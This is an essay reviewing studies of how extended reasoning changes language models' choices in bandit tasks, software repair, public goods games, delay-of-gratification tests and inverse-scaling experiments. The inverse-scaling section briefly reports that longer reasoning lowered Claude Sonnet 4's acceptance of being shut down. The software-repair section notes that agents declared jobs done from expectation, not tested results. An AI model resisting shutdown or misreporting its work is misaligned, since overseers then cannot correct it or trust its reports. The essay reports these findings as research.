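A player can do badly in a bandit task by trying the wrong arms or by misreading the results, and regret doesn't distinguish between the two. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a task that does. The player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. Only the final answer earns or loses points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn from the result.

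Each result changes the odds by a fixed factor. A red multiplies a button's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that the button is the biased one. In one 15-press game, the evidence came out like this:

| Button | Red | Green | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 44% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |
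| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 | 29% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% |

The right answer was A. At low effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered C after noting only that C had come up red twice. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted them for each button and answered A. It mainly compared the share of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, which happened to give the right ranking here. The same method would rank a button with one red from one press above a button with nine reds from ten, although the evidence for the second is about 22 times stronger.

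The best strategy turns out to be simple: always press the available button that is most likely to be biased, and name the most likely one at the end. Guiomar and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the best choice in every possible situation. This policy succeeds in about 68% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. They then split each player's shortfall into two parts:

- sampling loss: the optimal success rate minus the rate a perfect reasoner would reach with the evidence the player gathered
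- inference loss: that perfect reasoner's rate minus the player's actual rate

The team tested eight reasoning models at low and high effort and compared them with 46 people who each played 100 games. The table gives losses in percentage points for five of the models.

| Player | Sampling loss, low → high effort | Inference loss, low → high effort | Success, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 | 48.7% → 62.7% |
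| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 | 45.1% → 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 | 37.8% → 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 | 51.6% → 60.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 60.1% → 61.5% |
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.8% |

Across eight models, extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 12.4 points. Models and people had similar success rates for different reasons. People gathered evidence almost perfectly but made mistakes in using it, while models at high effort were good at using evidence but less good at gathering it.

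The final answers improved more than the presses, and the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press but only 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer. Invalid moves, such as choosing an unavailable button, don't explain it either. People could not make such moves in their version, but without the games in which a model made one, the gains were 10.4 and 3.9 points.

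Part of the difference comes from the task itself. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence and still lost only 7.3 points through sampling, so there was little sampling loss to remove. The scores understate how much the models' behaviour changed. With extended reasoning, they were on average 18 points more likely to press the biased button and 21 points more likely to name it as their final choice. But people lost only 1.5 points through sampling, so the models still had room to improve.

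Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a behavioural model to find out what had changed in the players' choices. Its most important parameter, κ, describes how firmly a player acts on its beliefs. For a player with perfect memory and no favourite button:

chance of naming a button = (its probability)^κ / sum of (each button's probability)^κ

In the game above, a player with κ = 1 would name A 44% of the time, matching its probability. A player with κ = 3 would name it 75% of the time, and one with a very high κ would almost always name it. Another parameter, β, describes memory and is unrelated to the β in the bandit formula. When it is zero, all evidence counts equally. When it is positive, older evidence counts less. When it is negative, the first results count most and the player is slow to change its mind. Further parameters describe how closely presses follow the evidence, the tendency to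 repeat the last press, fixed preferences for certain buttons, and attention to which buttons are available.

With extended reasoning, κ rose and β moved towards zero, so the models weighed the evidence more evenly and acted on it more firmly. They also repeated themselves less. The parameter for how closely their presses followed the evidence changed less and stayed below its optimal value. Across the language models, κ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. Extended reasoning thus seems to have helped the models act on what they knew when they had to commit to an answer, but it helped them less in choosing what to try next.

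These results come from a single version of the task, with one set of odds and four buttons. But the comparison between levels of reasoning effort keeps each model's weights fixed, so it is good evidence that extended reasoning itself improved the decisions.

### Agents that predict instead of testing

An agent that repairs software faces a practical version of the same problem. It can run a test, or it can reason about what would probably happen. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this choice in about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback. This is different from reasoning for too long, because an agent can do it without writing much.

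They describe three patterns. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted. Others issued a series of dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Still others gave up, or declared the job done, because of what they expected to happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without being told whether the repair had succeeded, and scored it from 0 for good use of feedback to 10 for none. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's.

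Reasoning models averaged 3.5 points and standard models averaged 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among standard models.

There are good reasons not to read this correlation as cause and effect. Smaller models had higher scores, and a weak model may both fail more often and handle feedback badly. Failure may also raise the score, if an agent falls back on speculation after several failed attempts. When o1 could use its built-in format for calling tools, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, but the change in format could have improved each figure independently.

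The comparison of o1 at two effort levels is more informative, and it favours more reasoning. At high effort, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems with an average overthinking score of 2.43, compared with 21.0% and 2.77 at low effort. Longer reasoning was therefore associated with slightly less overthinking, as Cuadron and colleagues define it.

The score is still useful for choosing between attempts. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score solved 27.3% of the problems and cost $800, while one run at high effort cost $1,400. This shows that the score can predict success, but not that reducing overthinking would make an agent succeed.

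### Better for one player, worse for the group

In all these tasks, one player's result determines whether a choice was good. In a public goods game, the result also depends on what other players do, and the best choice for one player can be bad for the whole group.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a simple public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared project. The game doubles the project's points and divides them equally among the four, including any who gave nothing.

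| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more points than contributing them, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps them, each player ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would get if everyone contributed.

Li and Shirado ran one round 100 times with each of eight models or settings:

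| Without extended reasoning | Contributed | With extended reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 93% |

Claude is the only case in the table that keeps the weights fixed, and its contribution rate hardly fell. Much of the drop in the other pairs may therefore come from differences in training. But prompting alone cut GPT-4o's contribution rate from 96% to 33% when the team made it reason in 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Breaking the problem into steps may have led GPT-4o to treat a question about sharing as one about personal payoff.

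Keeping the points in a single round was not a mistake, because the prompt gave the models no goal and that choice earns a player the most. But it hurt the group when Li and Shirado had four models play together for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 gained 740. These figures fit the rules if they count the group's total gain over keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

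Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a richer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute in every round, and its payoff from this stage was:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions / number of members

Players could also join a group whose members could use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each player would receive 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if no one contributed. Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and never took a free ride, defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and took a free ride 69% of the time. Its stated reason in one round was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

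o3-mini, however, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish. But the high-effort figure comes from a single run in which players swung between generosity and free riding. They also earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed, probably because each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

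## Experiments on patience and delayed reward

An intertemporal choice is a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. People often take the smaller reward and regret it, so extended reasoning could plausibly help. Researchers have run many tests of this kind on language models, but few of the tests vary how much the model reasons. It is also unclear what patience means for a model that can't use the reward.

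### Discounting

To discount a reward is to value it less because it comes later. Under exponential discounting, the value falls by the same proportion in every period of equal length:

value now = amount / (1 + δ)^(delay in years)

Here δ is the yearly discount rate. If δ is 1, or 100%, then £100 in a year is worth £50 today. People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic formula better, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

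value now = amount / (1 + k × delay in days)

A higher discount rate, k, means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which heroin users had a k of about 0.025 and the control group had a k of about 0.013.

Suppose someone with a k of 0.013 can have £50 today or £80 in 60 days. The £80 is worth 80 / (1 + 0.013 × 60) = £44.94 to her now, so she takes the £50. If both payments come 60 days later, the £50 is worth £28.09 now and the £80 is worth £31.25, so she plans to wait for the £80. But after 60 days she faces the original choice again and takes the £50. An exponential discounter never changes her mind in this way, because delaying both payments equally reduces their values by the same proportion.

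Changing one's mind like this is inconsistent, but a high discount rate isn't a mistake in itself, since some people need the money today. Only a few choices have a right answer for nearly everyone. Hardly anyone should wait four months for the same sum they could have now, or turn down twenty times as much money to avoid waiting a week.

### What patience can mean for a model

A language model can't eat a marshmallow or spend a dollar, and it loses nothing by waiting. Experimenters simulate the delay by writing in the prompt that another minute has passed. A model that picks the later reward may be comparing two numbers, imitating a person or following an instruction. None of these requires self-control in the human sense of resisting a desire.

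Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) show in *The Pushback Paradox* how much instructions matter. They gave 12 recent models two versions of a 15-cycle game. In one, a model would get one marshmallow for taking and two for waiting until the end, but the user ordered it to take. In the other, a model that took at once would get one marshmallow in every cycle, 15 in all, and one that waited until the end would get only three, but the user ordered it to wait.

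Seven of the 12 models mostly obeyed the instruction to wait, both in the version where waiting earned more marshmallows and in the one where taking did, and they nearly always gave the instruction as their reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both versions. When taking earned more, they ended up with 12 fewer marshmallows because they did what the user said, so how often they waited is poor evidence of patience on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 waited when waiting earned more and almost always took when taking earned more.

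How long a model waits therefore means little unless we know the payoffs and the instructions. For an assistant that advises people, waiting time matters less than whether the model weighs a delay as the user's situation requires.

### The marshmallow experiments

Two studies from Carleton University adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which preschool children could have one treat now or two if they waited. Each run had 20 steps, which the prompt presented as minutes. At every step, the model wrote a thought and then answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2. Waiting carried no penalty or risk, so a model with no other instructions had no reason to eat early.

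But most runs did include other instructions. The prompt could assign the model the role of a child, an adult or an elderly person, and could describe it as craving sweets, liking them or feeling neutral about them. Some models also saw what others in their group had chosen. Each model had a tool for asking itself questions, which was compulsory in half of the conditions and optional in the other half.

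Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran this test 19,200 times with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They expected more prescriptive prompts, including compulsory self-questioning, to help the model hold out, but found the opposite. Compulsory questioning multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 1.42, which would raise a 2% chance to about 2.8%. The model held out in 74.1% of runs with compulsory questioning and 77.6% with optional questioning. Nearly two-thirds of that gap was present at the first decision.

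Manakina and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the questions drew attention to the temptation. The roles had far larger effects than the questions. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in by 66, and playing someone who felt neutral about sweets instead of craving them cut the odds by 97%. When the team removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly all the models held out.

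Gemini therefore rarely gave in unless the prompt assigned it a character who would be likely to. If a model has to play a child who craves sweets, eating the marshmallow may be the right way to play the role. Compulsory questioning still did slightly worse than optional questioning after the team removed parts of the roles, so role-play can't explain all of its effect. But models in both conditions wrote a thought at every step, so the experiment compared two amounts of brief reasoning and didn't test reasoning against none.

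*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extended the experiment to eight models and 84,540 runs. The odds ratio for compulsory questioning shrank to 1.10. Seeing other models' choices had earlier made Gemini more likely to give in, but it made no clear difference in the extended experiment.

They report that models gave in 17.6% of the time, but their counts (14,025 of 84,540 runs) give 16.6%. The higher figure is probably an unweighted average across the 512 combinations of model and condition, because it matches the averages they give elsewhere for those combinations. The gap is too small to affect their conclusions.

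The larger study also looked at the reasons models gave. Bogdanov and colleagues took the last thought before each model gave in and had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort these rationales into seven types. Two of the authors checked 200 of the labels and agreed with most of them. Impulse and cost-benefit arguments were by far the most common:

| Rationales for giving in | Impulse or craving | Cost-benefit argument |
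|---|---|---|
| All | 37.4% | 34.4% |
| Child role | 53.8% | 11.6% |
| Elderly role | 18.7% | 63.8% |
| Last six steps | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| Self-questioning optional | 39.4% | 32.6% |
| Self-questioning compulsory | 35.6% | 36.1% |

When only a few steps remained, the models justified taking one marshmallow over two with cost-benefit arguments more often than with impulse. Such arguments are hard to make when waiting has no downside, and hardest when so little waiting is left. Another 19.7% of the late rationales mentioned fatigue or boredom, although a model doesn't get tired. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely repeating the way people talk about self-control.

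Requiring models to question themselves made them slightly more likely to give in and made their reasons sound slightly more calculated. This would be expected if deliberation makes bad choices sound better reasoned. But the effect is only a few percentage points, and nobody tested whether readers found the calculated reasons more convincing.

### Does more reasoning bring more contradiction?

Bogdanov and colleagues make the stronger claim that more reasoning goes with more self-contradiction. They divided the rationales into four groups by what they call reasoning density and counted how many in each group contained both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating. The approximate counts below are calculated from their percentages.

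| Reasoning density | Rationales | Self-contradictory | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 3,479 | 0.43% | 15 |
| Second quarter | 3,452 | 1.54% | 53 |
| Third quarter | 3,404 | 1.15% | 39 |
| Highest quarter | 3,445 | 1.89% | 65 |

Contradictions are more than four times as common in the densest quarter of rationales as in the least dense. Most of the increase comes between the lowest quarter and the second, and the rate then falls in the third before rising again in the fourth. The correlation between density and contradiction is only 0.040. The link is weak, but this figure somewhat understates it, because contradictions are so rare here that the correlation could not exceed about 0.19 even if the densest rationales contained all of them.

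A bigger problem is that the paper's abstract describes the finding as one about longer deliberation, but density is the number of connecting words, such as "because", "if", "would" and "but", per 100 words. A single sentence can therefore have a higher density than a long text.

The two measures also overlap. The sentence "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now" has a very high density of connecting words (two out of 11). It also counts as a contradiction because it contains both "better to wait" and "I'll eat", even though it makes sense as a description of giving in to temptation. Some of the correlation may come from sentences like this one.

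Differences between models and between steps may explain more of the link between connecting words and contradictions. Devstral Small, a coding model, produced less than a tenth of the rationales but nearly a third of the contradictions, and its density of connecting words was also above average. Late rationales had more connecting words and more contradictions than early ones, perhaps because there is more to explain about waiting after 15 steps of it.

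The analysis also covers only models that stopped waiting. To show that dense reasoning leads to worse choices, Bogdanov and colleagues would have to compare these models' rationales with the reasoning of models that kept waiting at the same step.

Most of the eight models are also small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither Carleton study compares reasoning models with standard ones, or the same model with thinking on and off. Both studies test brief written thoughts in a role-playing game, so they provide little evidence about extended reasoning.

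### Money now or money later

In an early experiment, Goli and Singh (2023) varied the amount of reasoning in a single model, GPT-4. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* describes how they offered it a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, set using yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%. At 100%, for example, the choice was between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 in 13 months.

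GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% of the time when the prompt told it to think step by step and explain its decision. Its estimated yearly discount rate fell from around 200% to around 130%, but Goli and Singh cite rates below 100% for people.

The reasoning also made GPT-4 respond more strongly to the interest rate. This is better evidence of improvement than the extra patience, because a good decision should depend on how much waiting earns. GPT-3.5, which only answered directly, chose the later reward about equally often whether the interest rate was 5% or 200%.

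But GPT-4's preferences varied with the language of the question. Goli and Singh asked the same questions in 22 languages, and GPT-4's direct answers favoured the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. That 24-point difference is larger than the gain from step-by-step reasoning.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, come closer to testing extended reasoning because they ran Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. They also compared two versions of Olmo 3, one trained to think at length and one trained only to follow instructions. Their first tests checked whether choices were consistent. For example, a model should pick the same option when the order changes, and a model that picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Thinking models did better on these tests across several model families.

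Thinking also helped with gambles. Without it, models often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether its expected value was above or below the certain sum. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply where the two were equal.

The improvement didn't carry over to delays. Tak and colleagues offered pairs such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, and fitted this formula to the answers:

chance of choosing later = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

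The premium is how much larger the later sum is, as a proportion of the sooner one. The function σ turns any number into a probability. In orderly discounting, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, longer waits required smaller premiums. A person with that pattern might want an extra $10 to wait a week but only $5 to wait a month.

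Most of the models, including several thinking variants, showed no orderly discounting of delayed rewards. Qwen3-8B showed it with thinking on or off, so its orderly choices didn't depend on thinking. Turning thinking on did change the premium at which it chose the later reward for a given delay.

One possible reason for the difference between gambles and delays is that a model that maximises expected money can choose between gambles with a simple calculation. Calculating whether to wait also requires a discount rate, which these prompts didn't supply. A model that ignored the delay and always took the larger sum would also show no orderly discounting, and that may be a sensible policy for a system that loses nothing by waiting. But that policy can't explain why Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer waits.

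Thinking also did not remove an inconsistency in how Qwen3-4B priced small household items. On average, with thinking on, the model would sell them for $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them, so someone could make money by buying a mug from it and selling the mug back.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning can have opposite effects in two models of the same family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They gave both models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, such as one between $31 today and $85 in seven days. They then varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which the answer changed from "now" to "later". The models answered either directly or after writing a short justification, and in some runs they had to answer as a heroin user.

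| Model and role | Questions with a switching point, direct answer | Questions with a switching point, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 26 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 8 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Written reasoning made the smaller model much less responsive to the amount on offer. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, repeating that money today is available immediately and can meet immediate needs. Under the hyperbolic formula, that choice would require a discount rate k above 2.7, about 200 times the figure for ordinary people. When the later sum was $85, the model also mentioned inflation, but prices would have to almost triple in a week to make $85 worth less than $31 today.

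The larger model became somewhat more responsive after writing its reasons. The results show that a stock phrase about money can override a twentyfold difference in reward. They don't show what long reasoning would do, because both models ran without their thinking mode and wrote at most a few sentences.

### Following a user's priorities

When a user says what matters to her, a model can serve her well or badly whatever its own discount rate. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, using 12 models and eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount payable in one week, which started at 20 cents and fell by one cent per question to 13. The model had to give the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait.

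In some runs the prompt told the model to be future-oriented, and in others to be present-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, where a higher number means more patience. They then measured how far the instruction moved it:

manipulability = average factor when future-oriented − average factor when present-oriented

Only DeepSeek-reasoner (an updated version of R1) and grok-3-mini (a small reasoning model from xAI) came close to the highest possible score of 0.33. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, becoming less patient when the prompt told it to think of the future. The full-sized grok-3, which isn't a reasoning model, gave the same answer every time.

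This suggests that reasoning helps a model act on what the user asks for, but the comparison is between different models. The prompt also told every model to return only a number. Reasoning models could still work through the list before answering, while standard models had no room to do so.

The test is also easier than it looks. A model gets the top score for patience if it switches to the later payment at the first chance, when the choice is 19 cents in one week or 20 cents in four. Anyone with a yearly discount rate below about 143% should do the same. A high manipulability score therefore shows that a model understood which end of the list the user wanted, but not that it could tell a careful saver from someone with ordinary credit card debt.

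Neither reasoning model adjusted its choices to where the user lived, but both became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster and more patient when it assigned them the role of finance minister.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a test with a clearer right answer. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline by which the money had to arrive. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so choosing the larger sum is a mistake even though it looks patient.

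The experiment covered 30 models. The version of Qwen3-4B studied most closely chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the prompt listed the options. Only frontier models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family were right at least 95% of the time. Some of these are reasoning models, but this is again a comparison between different models. The smaller Claude models passed by using a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

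### When the text argues for one choice and the answer is the other

In a few questionnaire runs, the written reasoning contradicted the answer. Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user, had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14 today because it could use the money for immediate needs, but it answered "later".

In another case, the model chose between $47 immediately and a larger sum after 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, the model argued for taking the $47 and answered "now". At $925, it gave almost the same argument but answered "later". If the extra dollar caused the change, the reasoning did not show it. The change may also have been random, since a search for a switching point can return an exact figure even when the answers near it vary by chance.

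In the $280 case, the model's reasoning favoured $14, which few people would choose, but its final answer was sensible. A user who followed the reasoning instead of the answer would have received $266 less. This is the reverse of the knowing-doing gap in bandit tasks, where Gemma 2 often worked out the right button and then pressed another.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't report how often such contradictions occurred, so these cases show only that they can happen. The cases fit the team's finding that, in prompts without written reasoning, the model's internal activity already separated "now" from "later" before it began its reply.

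A model's reasoning can support its answer even when the choice is bad. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, was offered $54 today or $54 in 117 days. It wrote that waiting might help with impulse control and answered "later", although the delay brought no extra money.

A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its action can also arise because the model misunderstood the task, rather than because it ignored its own reasoning. In 13 of 20 trials of the version of Bühler and colleagues' game where the user ordered the model to wait, Qwen3-30B-A3B waited for 14 cycles and then took the marshmallow in the last one. It explained that it had waited for all 15 cycles and would now receive its three marshmallows, but by taking one it had forfeited them. The model seems to have thought that the game was over and that "take" meant collecting the prize. Its explanation didn't match the rules, but it revealed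 the misunderstanding that probably led to the mistake.

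## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In the button task, the same model made better choices when it thought more, and on BANGLAPLAN more thinking helped with both easy and hard problems. But on some questions, a model does worse the longer it reasons. It is easy to exaggerate this overthinking, because long answers are often wrong for another reason.

### The effect of difficulty

Because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors, long answers can look worse overall even when the extra reasoning helps. In this invented case, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

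| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard questions | 3 of 10 right (30%) | 45 of 90 right (50%) |
| All questions | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 55 of 100 right (55%) |

Long answers are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions. Their overall accuracy is 29 points lower because 90 of the 100 long answers are to hard questions.

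*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM, a test about what the people in a story believe, were very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But long, wrong answers were also most common on the hardest questions, so the peak alone doesn't show that length lowered accuracy.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, but mistakes may still be causing the extra length rather than the reverse. A model may make a mistake early, run into contradictions and keep writing to try to resolve them. To rule this out, an experimenter has to set the length instead of letting the model choose it.

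### Two ways to vary length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both approaches on nine reasoning models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. "Inverse scaling" means that performance falls as a resource increases, in this case the amount of reasoning.

In the controlled design, the prompt combined a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" with a token budget. For OpenAI's models, the team used low, medium and high effort instead. In the natural design, the prompt mentioned no budget, and the team collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

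Each design has a weakness. When a model sets its own reasoning length, a longer trace may still be a result of difficulty with the question rather than a cause of error. In the controlled design, bigger budgets did lead to longer traces, but the link was modest, and a word like "ultrathink" might change how a model approaches a question as well as how much it writes. A decline in accuracy is therefore more convincing when it appears in both designs.

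Both designs lengthen a single trace. Test-time compute can also be used to generate several separate answers and vote among them, or to search over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that these methods fail in different ways, so a decline under one is no evidence about the others.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out inverse scaling. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

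### Irrelevant detail

The simplest task was to count two things, so the answer was always 2. A prompt might begin with the statement that the model has an apple and an orange, and end with the question of how many fruits it has. One to five distractors came in between, either mathematical statements, for instance about probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

With mathematical distractors, all the models were nearly perfect when they reasoned little or not at all. The results for three of them changed with length as follows:

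| Distractors | Model | Controlled design | Natural design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | near 100% → 85–90% | similar fall |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | no comparable fall | 70% → 30% with five distractors |
| Mathematics | o3 | stable | slight fall |
| Python | Claude Opus 4 | near 100% → about 80% | smaller fall |
| Python | DeepSeek-R1 | no clear change | no clear change |
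| Python | o3 | rise | rise with one distractor, unclear with more |

Claude Opus 4 provides the best evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, because its accuracy fell in both designs and with both kinds of distractor. R1's accuracy fell much more, but only at natural length, and some of its traces may have been long because the distractors had already sidetracked it. o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote less on the mathematical version.

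The reasoning traces often began with the distractors, turned to the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. The models also tried to use everything in the prompt, which helps in school mathematics problems, where nearly every number matters, but hurts when the prompt contains distractors.

Irrelevant detail does not always make longer reasoning less accurate. GSM-IC, one of the four arithmetic sets, adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on it. A stray sentence may be easier to ignore when the question itself requires arithmetic. In the counting task, only the distractors seemed to require any work.

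*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural design on other tasks. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems. It rose on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and on TauBench-Retail, which simulates customer service in a shop. When the experimenters added "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't help, accuracy fell with length on every task and for every model, and the models used more tokens.

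This is good evidence that distractors change the relationship between length and accuracy, because the experimenters added them deliberately. It is weaker evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, because they did not control how long each answer was.

### Familiar puzzles

A model may also overthink because it mistakes an easy question for a famous hard one. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 counting questions that resembled well-known paradoxes. One began like the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two who share a birthday. It described a room of n people and gave the probability of a shared birthday, but the task was to count the rooms, so the answer was 1.

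The traces often began with a comparison of the problem to the birthday paradox or another famous puzzle, and the models then applied that puzzle's complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse with longer reasoning in both designs.

Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy in the controlled design, most clearly for o3. This is probably because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model's answer depended more on the actual question. The result supports the idea that mistaken recognition caused the errors, which is especially useful for o3 because OpenAI doesn't publish its full reasoning. But o3's accuracy was fairly stable across its natural answer lengths. Mistaken recognition can therefore cause errors in both short and long reasoning, and longer reasoning makes the problem worse only in some models.

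### Drifting from a sensible guess

Another task was closer to an everyday judgment. The models had to predict the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as how much they studied, how much they slept and how stressed they were. Gema and colleagues measured the typical size of the errors:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted grade − actual grade)²)

Hours of study were the best predictor of actual grades, with a correlation of 0.73. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 gave them only slightly too little weight. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. This evidence comes from the predictions, so it holds whether or not the written reasoning is faithful.

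The effect varied by model. In the controlled design, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini became steadily less accurate as their reasoning lengthened, Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. When the models reasoned at their natural length, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini showed a clear decline in accuracy.

Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt largely solved the problem. Claude Opus 4 then kept focusing on study hours at every reasoning budget, and the traces showed that models searched the examples for the most similar students. Without examples, a model that reasons for longer can generate more plausible influences on a grade but has no data for ranking them. A model is in much the same position when someone asks it for advice without supplying comparable cases.

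Longer reasoning also shifted answers to some questions that have no correct answer. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down. As reasoning increased, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and barely changed for R1. On most of the 15 question sets about AI risk, longer reasoning made little or no clear difference.

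### Abandoning a correct answer

Reasoning models can introduce errors when they check their work. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases from Marjanović and colleagues' study of R1 in which the model reached the right answer, rejected it during verification and then reached a wrong one through a longer line of reasoning. It also cites Zeng and colleagues' finding that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it. The number of times they write "Wait" grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

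Whether revision helps depends partly on how often the model was right to begin with:

new accuracy = old accuracy − right answers dropped + wrong answers corrected

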